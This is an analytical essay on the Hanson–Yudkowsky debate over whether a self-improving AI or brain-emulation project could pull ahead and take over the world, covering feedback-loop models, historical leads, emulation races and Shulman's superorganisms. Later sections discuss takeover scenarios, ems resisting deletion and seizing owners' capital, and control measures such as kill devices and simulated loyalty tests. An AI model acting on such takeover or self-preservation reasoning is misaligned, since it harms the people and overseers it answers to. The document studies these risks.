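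Suppose the first term is 0.4 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If the new loop adds 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the eleventh doubling takes two years. If the loop adds 0.7, the total is 1.1 and the eleventh doubling takes six months. If doublings kept getting shorter in this way, infinitely many would fit into about fifteen years. Roodman fitted this equation to world output, with his B equal to the total minus one.

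However, the elasticities are unlikely to stay constant. For instance, a program that already runs at half of the hardware's maximum efficiency can at most double its speed. If AI speeds up only some parts of the research, the other parts will eventually limit overall progress, so Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts".

Experiments are another possible bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the value of a in the formula Hanson used to combine growth modes, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is now research labor and y is the chips available for experiments. Starting from equal amounts of each, an unlimited supply of AI researchers can only double research output if a is −1, but can raise it without limit if a is 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out which case is closer to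 the truth in a 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how the balance of researchers and chips responded to changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote it as a requirement that the product of three numbers exceed one. The first, the return to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third, the extra research productivity that comes with one more point on the index, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

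They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. In a survey, engineers at the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models had made them four times as productive, and those models had gained 16 index points since February 2025. The product of the three numbers is about 0.6, well short of one. The survey answers are probably too high, which would make the true product even lower.

The conclusion is less certain than these figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent is enough. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 percent. But laboratories have begun to use far more computing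 power for AI that writes code, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, two of the researchers called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems right, because the data are too rough to show whether the loop is strong enough.

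### Whether the loop fits inside one laboratory

A strong self-improvement loop favors a single project only if the project can run it alone. Suppose a laboratory's models can find better algorithms, test them on chips it already owns and use the results to train better models. The laboratory then doesn't need to trade and can keep its discoveries secret while it accelerates. If it also needs more chips, power and outside data, it has to raise money and buy from companies that also supply its rivals. Relying on trade slows the loop and gives others time to respond, although the firm with the best models may still pull ahead by earning more and buying more chips.

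Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends on chips. According to a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it has brought gains of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until the laboratory had more computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish AI that is good at improving algorithms from AI that is good at most economically valuable work, and think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in the narrower skills. That would fit poorly with Hanson's picture, in which the whole economy speeds up together.

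The speed of a feedback loop matters as much as its strength. Yudkowsky pointed out that the number of neutrons in the first nuclear pile, in 1942, doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share that arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. He thought an AI could likewise improve itself quickly by rewriting its software, without waiting for new chip factories.

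Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out the speed limit. His version of k is

R = χ·a / σ

where a is the boost that better AI could give to later research, χ the fraction of it that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above one, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but their growth rate can never exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of a cycle. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double. To double in a week, it would need a cycle of about four days. *Foom Update*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes foom as taking days to weeks, so a laboratory that needs months to train and test each model is much too slow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, makes a related argument that faster-than-exponential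 progress would probably end once developers could not shorten the cycle any further.

A group of laboratories can also sustain an acceleration that none of them could sustain alone. Suppose that each improvement at one of three laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.25 at each of the other two. The 0.6 is too low for any laboratory to accelerate by itself, but the total across the group is 1.1, which is enough. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that share heavily get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years despite putting in more research effort. He chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not a forecast. The simulation does show that leaks between competitors can speed up the whole industry while keeping any one member from getting far ahead, so Hanson's combination of claims is consistent.

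Yudkowsky recognized how much depends on such leaks. He asked why the leading country has not left all the others behind if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to produce. He answered that knowledge crosses borders, so China could grow at 8 percent a year by importing what others had already discovered, while Australia grew at 3 percent. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements could not spread to another species. He still expected a local explosion, because high enough returns would let one project finish before anyone could copy it. But he had seen open-source chess programs improve faster because their developers shared algorithms. He wrote that this and Hanson's argument about shared standards had moved him significantly toward taking the distributed outcome seriously.

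## Past inventions as evidence on whether one project can pull ahead

Hanson believed that someone had already tried a plan much like the one Yudkowsky feared. He opened the 2008 debate with UberTool, an imaginary firm that improves its tools in secret, and then described a real team that seemed to have the same advantages but never overtook anyone. Yudkowsky agreed that the team had not pulled ahead but disagreed with Hanson about why.

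### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

In Hanson's terms, one kind of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. These links can form a loop, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the loop is short and its links are strong, all its tools may improve very quickly. Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing a plan from UberTool, a firm that thinks it has found such a loop. UberTool plans to spend millions on the loop and sell at most a few minor patents until it is ready to dominate most industries. The possible profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, but Hanson asked what would convince the investors that the firm had even that chance.

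Of the people Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the mouse, came closest to trying it. In a 1962 report, Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools to help people develop still better tools. He then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for many years. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the system of linked documents on which the web is based, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. But he had understood the most powerful invention of his century long before most people, and he had a working set of tools for improving tools.

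Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its ideas eventually spread widely, but the team did not displace anyone, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had been able to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed with a plan that had failed for Engelbart.

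Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools could not do the thinking. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text is easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the work of writing happens inside the brain, where computers of that time could not help. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much effort writers spent fighting the typewriter, an expected productivity gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. Small gains of this kind soon run out. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a team becomes 50 percent more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10 percent and then one of 1 percent. The team ends up about 67 percent faster (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), far too little to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

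Engelbart's team also depended on that outside world for most of its progress. It could not improve the chips or electricity it bought. If such a team creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, as Yudkowsky supposed, making it 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent. With the same productivity gain, a project that created 90 percent of its own progress would speed up by 45 percent. This is why Yudkowsky thought an AI could succeed where Engelbart had not. If the tool is itself a mind, it can take over more and more of the work outsiders used to do.

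Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive than they were in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that even a large gain is unimpressive if it happens only once. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can process its own code and make itself 50 percent faster. But the faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements, so a second pass achieves little.

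Both explanations may be partly right, but they have different implications for AI. If useful tools need thousands of small insights from many users, an AI project will need those users too. If Engelbart's trouble was that people still had to do the inventing, a capable enough AI might find those insights by itself. Engelbart's failure is a poor test of either explanation because he ran short of money, showed his best work in public and never tried to keep a lead, so he did not carry out the secret part of UberTool's plan.

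### What makes a lead large or small

Hanson next considered a more ordinary case, in which several firms compete to make the next lawnmower or cell phone. He listed the factors that determine how far ahead the best product will be. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and suggested more, many of which Hanson added to the list the two men later printed.

| Factor | Effect on the gap between competitors |
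|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Widens it |
| Cumulative advantage | Widens it, because winners gain resources that help them to win again |
| Grabbing a resource first | Widens it if the resource is cheap to seize and defend |
| Number of competitors | With more of them, the best is closer to the second best but further above the average |
| Effort | Widens it as competitors work longer or spend more before the result |
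| Lumpy design | Widens it, because a few crucial choices decide quality |
| Interdependence | Narrows it, because the winner's suppliers gain too |
| Information leaks | Narrow it, because rivals copy the best |
| Shared standards | Narrow it, because rivals can make better use of leaks |
| Legal barriers | Widen it if they stop rivals from sharing |
| Antitrust action | Narrows it by limiting how much a few can win |
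| Sharing deals | Rivals who own shares in one another tolerate a wider gap, but also exchange more information |
| Many niches | Let competitors survive by serving different needs |
| Sensitivity to quality | Widens the gap in sales if buyers respond strongly to small differences |
| Network effects | Can keep users with a popular product even if a rival is better |

An example shows how much lumpiness matters. Suppose each firm designing a lawnmower makes 100 choices, has an even chance of getting each one right, and scores a point for each right choice. Nearly three-quarters of firms will score between 45 and 55. If a single choice is worth all 100 points, half the firms will score 100 and the other half nothing. Hanson thought that insights vary enormously in scope, with many small ones and a few large ones. A large insight gives a permanent advantage, whereas a small one is useful only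 while the problem it solves matters.

Yudkowsky focused mostly on cumulative advantage and two factors of his own. First, he expected competitors with very different designs to vary more in performance. Second, he added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for improving that competitor. He thought these factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

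The list is a useful guide to what to look for, but Hanson gave the factors no weights. If an AI industry had many leaks and also a very lumpy design, the list alone would not show which mattered more. Projects can also influence some of the factors. Hanson suggested that projects worried about losing a race could share information or buy stakes in one another, so that each would profit if another won.

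### Why Hanson thought leads had shrunk

Hanson's main evidence for the power of information leaks was that the gains from farming and industry had spread much more widely than those from the first life or from human brains. In a June 2008 post, *History of Transition Inequality*, he tried to measure the change by counting descendants. In Europe, Africa and Bali, about 20 to 50 percent of the population after farming arrived seemed to come from the invading farmers. The rest came from local people, who had learned the new methods quickly enough to survive. For industry, he started from Western Europe's share of world population in 1500, about 18 percent. He doubted that more than half of the people alive in 2008 descended from those Europeans, and concluded that they had gained less than a factor of 2.5. Dividing 50 by 18 gives nearly 2.8, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

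Counting descendants makes the industrial transition look more equal than it was. Industry has existed for only about ten generations, which leaves little time for one population to replace another. Hanson conceded that Western Europeans gained more in output than in descendants. They also gained military power, and European states ruled much of the world in the nineteenth century. A small lead in descendants therefore does not mean the people who fell behind were safe.

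Hanson's explanation for the change is more convincing than the measurement. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post "Surprised by Brains", he pointed out that better brains could spread only as humans themselves spread, because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. Inventions can spread between human groups because people imitate and talk to one another, and differences of language and culture slow this spread but seldom stop it. Hanson asked what would prevent the next great innovation from spreading in the same way.

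Yudkowsky recognized computing as a recent case that fitted Hanson's pattern. People had constantly used computers to design better computers, yet no person, firm or country had turned an early lead into control of the world. He contrasted this with the atomic bomb, which briefly gave the United States a supreme military advantage. Nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual molecules, was so far developing gradually, like computing, with many laboratories relying on one another's advances.

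He did not expect this to last if machines began to produce most of what they needed. In 2008, a laboratory that found a way to make chips run 50 percent faster still needed a new factory to use it, so rivals had plenty of time to respond. If molecular machines could instead rebuild all the laboratory's hardware at once, and its researchers were brain emulations running on that hardware, the discovery would immediately make all their later research 50 percent faster.

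### Shared standards and accumulated content

Hanson thought that people who imagine such self-sufficient projects make a common mistake. In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay on economic self-sufficiency that he quoted during the debate, he argued that futurists keep picturing something like the small, independent tribes in which humans evolved. They imagine space colonies that produce everything for themselves, although an independent colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants to build one. They also imagine a single machine that can manufacture almost anything, which would have to control quality, manage waste and recover from errors automatically.

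Hanson argued that the idea of a local intelligence explosion depends on two assumptions. The first is that progress in one area of technology depends only on advances in that area, which a small group can keep producing at will. The second is that progress in that area alone is enough to let the group take over the world. He agreed that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but said that small groups that trade do too, and remain far ahead of the isolated ones.

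In the comments, Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that manufacturing would gradually become more automated. He argued that this need not make production local, because each group might automate one part of the process and send its products to the others. Yudkowsky replied that sending information costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer of 2008 did its own hard calculations instead of passing them to specialized machines far away. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably both well suited to the conditions of the time, and asked whether anyone really knew which way those conditions would change. Computing has since moved toward the specialization Hanson described, with large AI models doing most of their work on specialized chips in distant data centers.

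Hanson also expected AI developers to depend on one another's software, because he thought AI designs would converge on common standards as other technologies had. In "Shared AI Wins" he gave steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes as examples of early designs that lost out. Developers who keep to unusual standards tend to become marginal.

The argument also requires content to matter more than architecture. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. He argued that nobody could build a cell, an ecosystem or a developed economy that way, because each needs a lot of good content as well as a good structure.

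Yudkowsky suggested that a growing baby is an example of raw data fed into the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies are also born with information about which patterns to expect, and that parents direct babies' attention and tell them a great deal. In his view, an AI would therefore need to inherit much of what humanity already knows. Yudkowsky expected programmers to supply less of this knowledge at the start and the AI to learn more by itself.

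This exchange shows a weakness in Hanson's distinction between content and architecture. He counted a baby's inborn expectations as content because they help it notice the right things. But they are also part of how a brain is built, so someone else could just as well call them architecture. Without a way to separate the two, it is hard to measure which matters more.

### Twenty insights

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson gave an example of twenty insights and assumed that each one makes the system just effective enough to find the next. He claimed that the resulting factor of about a million (2^20) would be nowhere near enough for a local explosion. He did not explain why, but a rough comparison makes the claim plausible. If the project begins with the output of ten people, twenty doublings give it the output of about ten million. The world has more than three billion workers, and the project would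 need 29 doublings to match them. But the comparison treats one very capable mind as equal to many ordinary ones, which Yudkowsky would not have accepted.

Copying changes the result even more than the number of insights does. If rivals learn ten of the twenty insights, the leader ends up 1,024 times as effective as they are, instead of the million times it would reach without copying. If rivals stay one insight behind, the leader is never more than twice as effective, however many insights it finds. To pull far ahead, a project therefore needs both a long series of large discoveries and a way to keep most of them from rivals.

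Hanson saw little sign of such a series of insights. The AI research he knew consisted of endless rearrangements of a few old architectural ideas, in systems that lacked content. He also asked whether natural selection had ever come across a dense run of powerful insights. Yudkowsky objected, in a separate exchange, that Hanson was combining two questions: whether a compact theory of intelligence exists, and whether some group can find it in a reasonable time. Slow progress in the past is much weaker evidence about the first question than about the second.

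### Yudkowsky's case for locality

Yudkowsky did offer an example from natural selection. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans built a civilization. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together cannot do what one person can. He inferred that most of the difference in ability comes from how the human brain works rather than its size.

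He suggested that each improvement had made the next one easier to reach. A better ability to understand other individuals may have led to better self-understanding, then to language and politics, which rewarded still greater intelligence. This series did not require natural selection to speed up, and it never began in chimpanzees.

To show how strange the result would have seemed beforehand, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue set before humans existed. A skeptic argues that if early humans can trade ideas, chimpanzees will be 95 percent as good at it, and that humans will gain from trading with them even if chimpanzees are worse at everything. The other speaker replies that nothing a chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it. Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to treat humans the same way, even if the AIs traded with one another.

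An AI might also differ from a human by more than a human differs from a chimpanzee. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and Yudkowsky saw no physical reason why a brain could not run a million times faster. At that speed, a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week.

These points concern how quickly an AI might improve. To show that the gains would stay in one project, Yudkowsky also needed his claim that AIs with different designs cannot easily trade what they have learned. He allowed that developers could build a family of similar AIs specially for sharing, and that a new general-purpose algorithm might be valuable enough to sell. But he thought that most improvements would not be worth translating between designs, and that as computers got cheaper, each AI could more easily learn from the same examples independently.

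His best argument was about timing. Before an AI can use an improvement from a differently built AI, it has to understand what the improvement does and how to rebuild it for its own design. An AI with that much understanding can already do AI research, so it can start improving itself. On this view, by the time AIs can trade improvements, one of them will already have begun a local explosion.

The argument works only if the AIs have to do the translating. Human engineers can also study a rival's method and adapt it, long before any AI is able to. Hanson's industry of developers with common standards relies on this kind of copying, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that it has since become routine in AI. Yudkowsky's argument would regain much of its force if AIs began to change their own designs faster than engineers at other companies could follow.

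### How much the cases can establish

Counting past failures cannot support a probability as low as 1 percent, Hanson's upper limit. About 300 similar projects would have to fail before anyone could be 95 percent confident that each had less than a 1 percent chance of taking over the world (0.99^300 is about 0.05). Whether history contains that many failures depends on which projects count as similar. Thousands of firms have used their own tools to make better tools, and none has taken over the world. But if the count includes only projects whose tools could do the inventing, it was still zero in 2008.

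The cases are more useful as evidence about copying. Leads were overwhelming when competitors could not acquire the winner's advantage, as with chimpanzees and human brains, and smaller when they could learn it, as with farming. Yudkowsky accepted that such barriers matter, and he assumed this in his argument about incompatible AIs. But with so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of copying from other differences, such as the growth of trade and the much shorter time industry has had to displace anyone.

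These cases cannot show which kind of competition AI projects will face. Engineers who read one another's papers, use the same software and change employers are in much the same position as people who saw their neighbors start to farm and could copy them. A project that lets an AI redesign itself in secret, in ways outsiders could not reproduce even if they learned of them, would be closer to the first humans among the apes.

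## The 2008 brain-emulation race and the objections to it

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post of 22 November 2008 in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson described how a race to build brain emulations, or ems, would go, from the first investments to an economy full of ems. He called it the AI scenario he understood best, and he left out every other kind of machine intelligence. Carl Shulman, one of the debate's guest writers, replied the same day, arguing from almost the same assumptions that the winner of such a race could take over the world.

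### From the first investors to a new growth rate

An em has little direct value if it costs more to run than any human worker earns, after allowing for its speed, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Society might therefore gain from a project with a 1 percent chance of success even if it cost a trillion dollars. Hanson did not expect anyone to pay that much, because investors would collect only a small part of the benefit and anyone in charge of a trillion dollars would hear too many crazy claims from clever people to believe this one.

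Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, since a $100 billion prize would then justify the risk. If thirty groups each had an independent 1 percent chance, at least one would succeed with a probability of about 26 percent. Most would fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer, and later groups would learn from the earlier groups' mistakes. Eventually one project would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative.

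News of even a very expensive em would attract enormous investment. Rivals using a different technique would need time to switch, but Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The leader would next try to simplify the emulation to make its em cheaper, while checking that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected the easy savings to cut costs by several factors of ten, but after that he expected further savings to quickly become hard to find. Sales would begin when an em cost substantially less than human workers in some profession. Selling would risk leaks, but he thought the revenue would be irresistible. It might then take months or years for regulators to approve ems and for customers to reorganize their work around them. Different projects might be the first to build a working em, to sell one, and to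 reach much lower costs.

Fast ems would then help design better ems and computer chips. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up and settle into a new growth rate, though even faster growth or physical limits might follow within a few years.

Hanson did not see how the leader could take over the world unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel. The winning firm's owners might make trillions, and the leading nation might at most dominate the world as much as Britain did after it began the Industrial Revolution. He thought self-interest would discourage the winners from wanton destruction, as it always had. Even dominance on Britain's scale would be considerable, since Britain came to rule about a quarter of the world's people.

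How much a one-year lead matters depends on how fast the ems run. The economist James Miller, the other guest writer, supposed that the first em might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. At that speed, each copy would do about five weeks of human work in a year, compared with a thousand years of work at a thousand times human speed. Hanson counted the one-year lead from the first working em, when ems would still be slow and expensive. But he expected the largest savings to come early and easily, so the leader might have a vast workforce before its rivals had any working ems.

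### Copies that agree with one another

Shulman first disputed Hanson's assumption that there would be no powerful cartel. He argued that a project could scan a few skilled people who shared an ideology and copy them. The thousands of experts previously for hire would give way to millions of workers who all started with the same aims. These workers could buy computing hardware in several countries, improve their own design and bargain with governments as a single bloc. Shulman thought no earlier cartel had been both so large and so united.

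He also described a version run by a government. Officials scan only loyal people with the right expertise, and test copies of them exhaustively, even to destruction. They regularly replace the working copies with saved earlier versions, so that experience cannot change anyone's loyalties. Some copies control military robots and watch the human population, while others do research at a thousand or a million times human speed. The result is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power with no effective rival in the world, and its domination would be far more extreme than Britain's.

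Shulman thought such a project could keep its secrets for at least a few months. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported communism, but it had more success with Nazi Germany, which they opposed. A staff of emulations copied from a few loyal people would have few such divided loyalties.

Hanson replied that a profit-seeking project would choose people for their sanity and their ability to earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be pathologically loyal. He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and doubted that early copies would cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel. He added that learning how to change human nature substantially would take time.

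The comparison with twins is weak because twins have separate memories from birth, whereas two copies made an hour ago share almost their entire lives, and a project can replace them before they grow apart. Hanson's point about profit is better, but it also supports Shulman's argument. Workers who stick together can keep prices high, so a profit-seeking executive might prefer to scan close friends or relatives who had passed loyalty tests.

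Shulman later asked Hanson for the probability that a secret government project with a six-month lead would create a singleton in this way. Hanson gave no number. He answered that being able to repossess ems' bodies and check their work histories was nowhere near enough to produce a totalitarian world regime, and that Shulman needed to explain how one would arise. Shulman said he had a detailed model but would need several posts to describe it.

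### A leader that does not need to hire, sell or trade

Shulman's next objection, in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", concerned the moment when Hanson expected sales to begin. If an em costs less than a human professional, it also costs less than the engineers who work on the project. The leader can stop hiring and make copies of its best engineers, who can study at high speed before it duplicates them again. Its progress then depends on how much hardware it has. Shulman wrote this as

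ds/dt = h · e(s)

Here s is the project's knowledge, measured in years of research work, and h is its hardware. The variable e is the number of em researchers each unit of hardware can run, and it rises as the project learns more.

Shulman claimed that only a very specific relation between e and s would give steady doubling, and that ten times as much hardware would turn it into an explosion. The equation supports only part of this. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles steadily with any amount of hardware, though ten times as much cuts a doubling time of a year to about five weeks. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 40 percent longer than the one before, and extra hardware only shortens them all. Growth explodes only if e rises faster than s, and in that case it needs no extra hardware. Steady growth could still be enough for a takeover, because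 with a doubling time of five weeks, a one-year lead amounts to about ten doublings, or a factor of a thousand.

A government could give its project the country's server farms for hardware. A private project could use fast ems to produce music, games and books, then sell them online without saying who had made them. Shulman also suggested a private project might approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, prove what it could do, and secure their support with promises or threats.

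Hanson called this a basic economic confusion, because selling ems makes the leader rich, but anyone else who is rich can also pay for research. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its em researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Hanson answered that the true cost of using something is what its owner could have earned by selling or renting it. If an em engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and customers would pay $150,000 to rent one, a leader that keeps the engineer in its own laboratory gives up $150,000, the same amount a rival would have to pay. Hanson added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves, large conglomerates would usually do better than smaller firms, and they do not. Miller agreed that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

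This reply works only if customers are ready to pay the $150,000. In Hanson's scenario, approval and acceptance take months or years. Until then, the leader gives up little by using its ems for research. Shulman argued that it might also prefer to wait, because selling could let rivals copy the design and destroy a very valuable monopoly. Rivals could still borrow, but only if lenders believed courts could enforce the debts afterwards. Shulman's argument is therefore stronger before a market opens, and Hanson's is stronger afterwards. If rivals are only a year behind and the market takes two years to open, most of the race happens before it opens.

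### Would governments take over?

Shulman also thought that a private race was unrealistic. He expected ems to push human wages below subsistence, upset the military balance and force democracies to either deny ems the vote or hand power to a new majority. He very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private company, and thought governments were more likely to let private citizens build nuclear missiles.

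Miller described how a race between states might begin. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, enough to prove that an em worked. The em would be far too expensive to be useful, but everyone would know that computers were getting cheaper. Governments would then spend trillions to win. The United States and China might both prefer to proceed slowly and safely, but each would be better off rushing, whatever the other did.

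Hanson replied that ems were not "intrinsically more winner-take-all" than most technologies that drive out competitors by lowering costs. He argued that firms and nations would adopt ems because they were profitable, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only in war. In a later post, "Total Tech Wars", he warned that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, so talk of winning by any means could create the race that people feared. He added that governments have a long record of wasteful projects to win technology races, partly because they overestimate the benefits of being first.

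Yudkowsky accepted that beliefs can bring about a race in some cases. In his view, if a technology improves smoothly, nobody can take over even when projects keep their work secret. If it improves more steeply, one project can take over only when the others fail to share, so expectations matter a great deal. But some technologies may have sudden jumps so large that one member of a group could take over even if the group shared everything. He put nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third.

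Hanson conceded in the same post that one group could gain a large advantage, depending on which technology is ready last. An em needs brain scanning, models of brain cells and cheap computers. If computers are last, ems will at first be barely cheaper than people, and they will replace workers gradually as hardware prices fall. If the last step is a breakthrough in modeling cells, and computers are already cheap, the group that makes it will immediately have ems that cost far less than human workers. Hanson agreed that this group could gain enormous wealth, and that if it believed itself at war it might try to turn the breakthrough into overwhelming military power.

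"Emulations Go Foom" does not mention this premise, although the leader's chances of taking over depend heavily on it. Constructed scenarios are useful for finding such premises, because critics can look for where a different assumption would change the ending. But if a scenario has eight steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 17 percent. Shulman's story has the same problem, because it depends on loyal templates, secrecy, hardware, rapid research and military control.

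### Emulations as superorganisms

Shulman developed his idea about copies in a 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He argued that competition would favor superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In an Oxford talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to social insects.

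The main advantage of superorganisms is that they can delete members freely. An emulation that cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored, so a superorganism can save an emulation at its best moment, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism can also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best graduate and delete the rest.

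Shulman thought ems with familiar human attitudes could be this willing to die. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. An em with a similar outlook might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Another might die for its cause as a soldier does, knowing that other copies would carry on.

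Once wages fell to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for the computers they needed to survive. Any country that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind countries that allowed them. Shulman also imagined a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would regard this as a disaster, but a superorganism might accept it because it could replace its losses from saved copies.

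He also saw possible benefits. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with inspection teams of copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise an alarm independently but send only short public messages, and the team would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets it had learned. Many superorganisms might combine in this way into a singleton that could prevent ruinous competition among ems but could also impose a permanent tyranny.

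Hanson replied on his blog in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human organizations produce strongly shared values only on small scales. The parts of one brain share more than the members of a family do, and a firm shares more than a nation. Shared values also do not guarantee coordinated action, and the parts of a large system tend to diverge as they adapt to different conditions. He argued that property, contracts and trade can deliver most of the gains Shulman described. For example, an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it. Hanson concluded that em organizations might be somewhat larger than human ones, but saw no reason to expect them to cover the world.

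Hanson's best argument was that if brief copies of one central em do every task, that em has to be good at everything, and specialists will beat it at each job. There may be no known way to merge what different copies have learned back into a single mind. Shulman partly allowed for this by having a superorganism save a new version of an em after it learns a skill. But the longer an em spends becoming a specialist, the more time its values have to change. The size of the largest stable group therefore depends on how quickly ems acquire useful skills compared with how quickly their loyalties drift, and neither writer had any data on that.

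### Would the machines respect human property?

Even if no project, country or superorganism pulled ahead, ems as a group might take what humans owned. Yudkowsky could not believe that ems with ordinary human drives, who were smarter, faster and far more numerous than humans, would let human owners live off the ems' work for more than a week. A week would be about 19 years for ems running at a thousand times human speed.

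Shulman made the argument in detail in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", another of his posts in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice working in one of Google's server farms, all specializing in the same programming language. When a new language replaces it, investors train copies of another em, Bob, to use the new one. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and they know that Google will soon delete them all. Shulman asked whether they would accept this or use politics and violence to take capital from its owners. Other ems who expected the same fate might help them, and together they would have the numbers, the skills and perhaps the weapons to succeed.

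Shulman thought Hanson's peaceful economy, in which humans live on their investments, would disappear whether or not anyone could control the ems. Uncontrolled ems would be likely to seize their owners' wealth. Anyone who could make ems obedient enough to accept mass deletion could also use them to create a singleton.

As evidence, Shulman claimed that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority, citing *World on Fire*, Amy Chua's book about ethnic hatred of rich minorities. The killings of Armenians, Jews and Tutsi fit this pattern to varying degrees. These cases show that legal ownership gives little protection when a majority and its government turn against the owners. They don't show how often wealth leads to murder, because a list of genocides leaves out the rich minorities that nobody attacked.

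Shulman added that ems would not need to kill anyone. Suppose ten billion humans own all the capital and each receive $30,000 a year from it, while a trillion ems each earn $100 a year. If a government divided the total equally, everyone would get about $400. That would quadruple the ems' income and leave the humans to starve on little more than a dollar a day.

In "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", Hanson answered that people with ordinary personalities had accepted slavery, starvation and vast inequality in poor societies, most of them not totalitarian. He added that lenders would plan ahead. They could fit ems' bodies with devices to track and disable them, replace old versions gradually, and spread copies that would become obsolete together across different hardware. They could train each group of copies for several jobs, so that the group would survive if it lost one of them. They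 could also test in simulations whether an em would rebel, or let copies of the same em own the hardware and decide when to switch it off. If necessary, they could promise every em a retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world.

These methods are a reasonable answer to the claim that only fanatically obedient ems would tolerate such an economy. The historical comparison is less helpful, because slaves and the poor sometimes revolted even though they were no smarter or faster than their masters. The methods also protect whoever controls the hardware, who in a mature em economy might be other ems.

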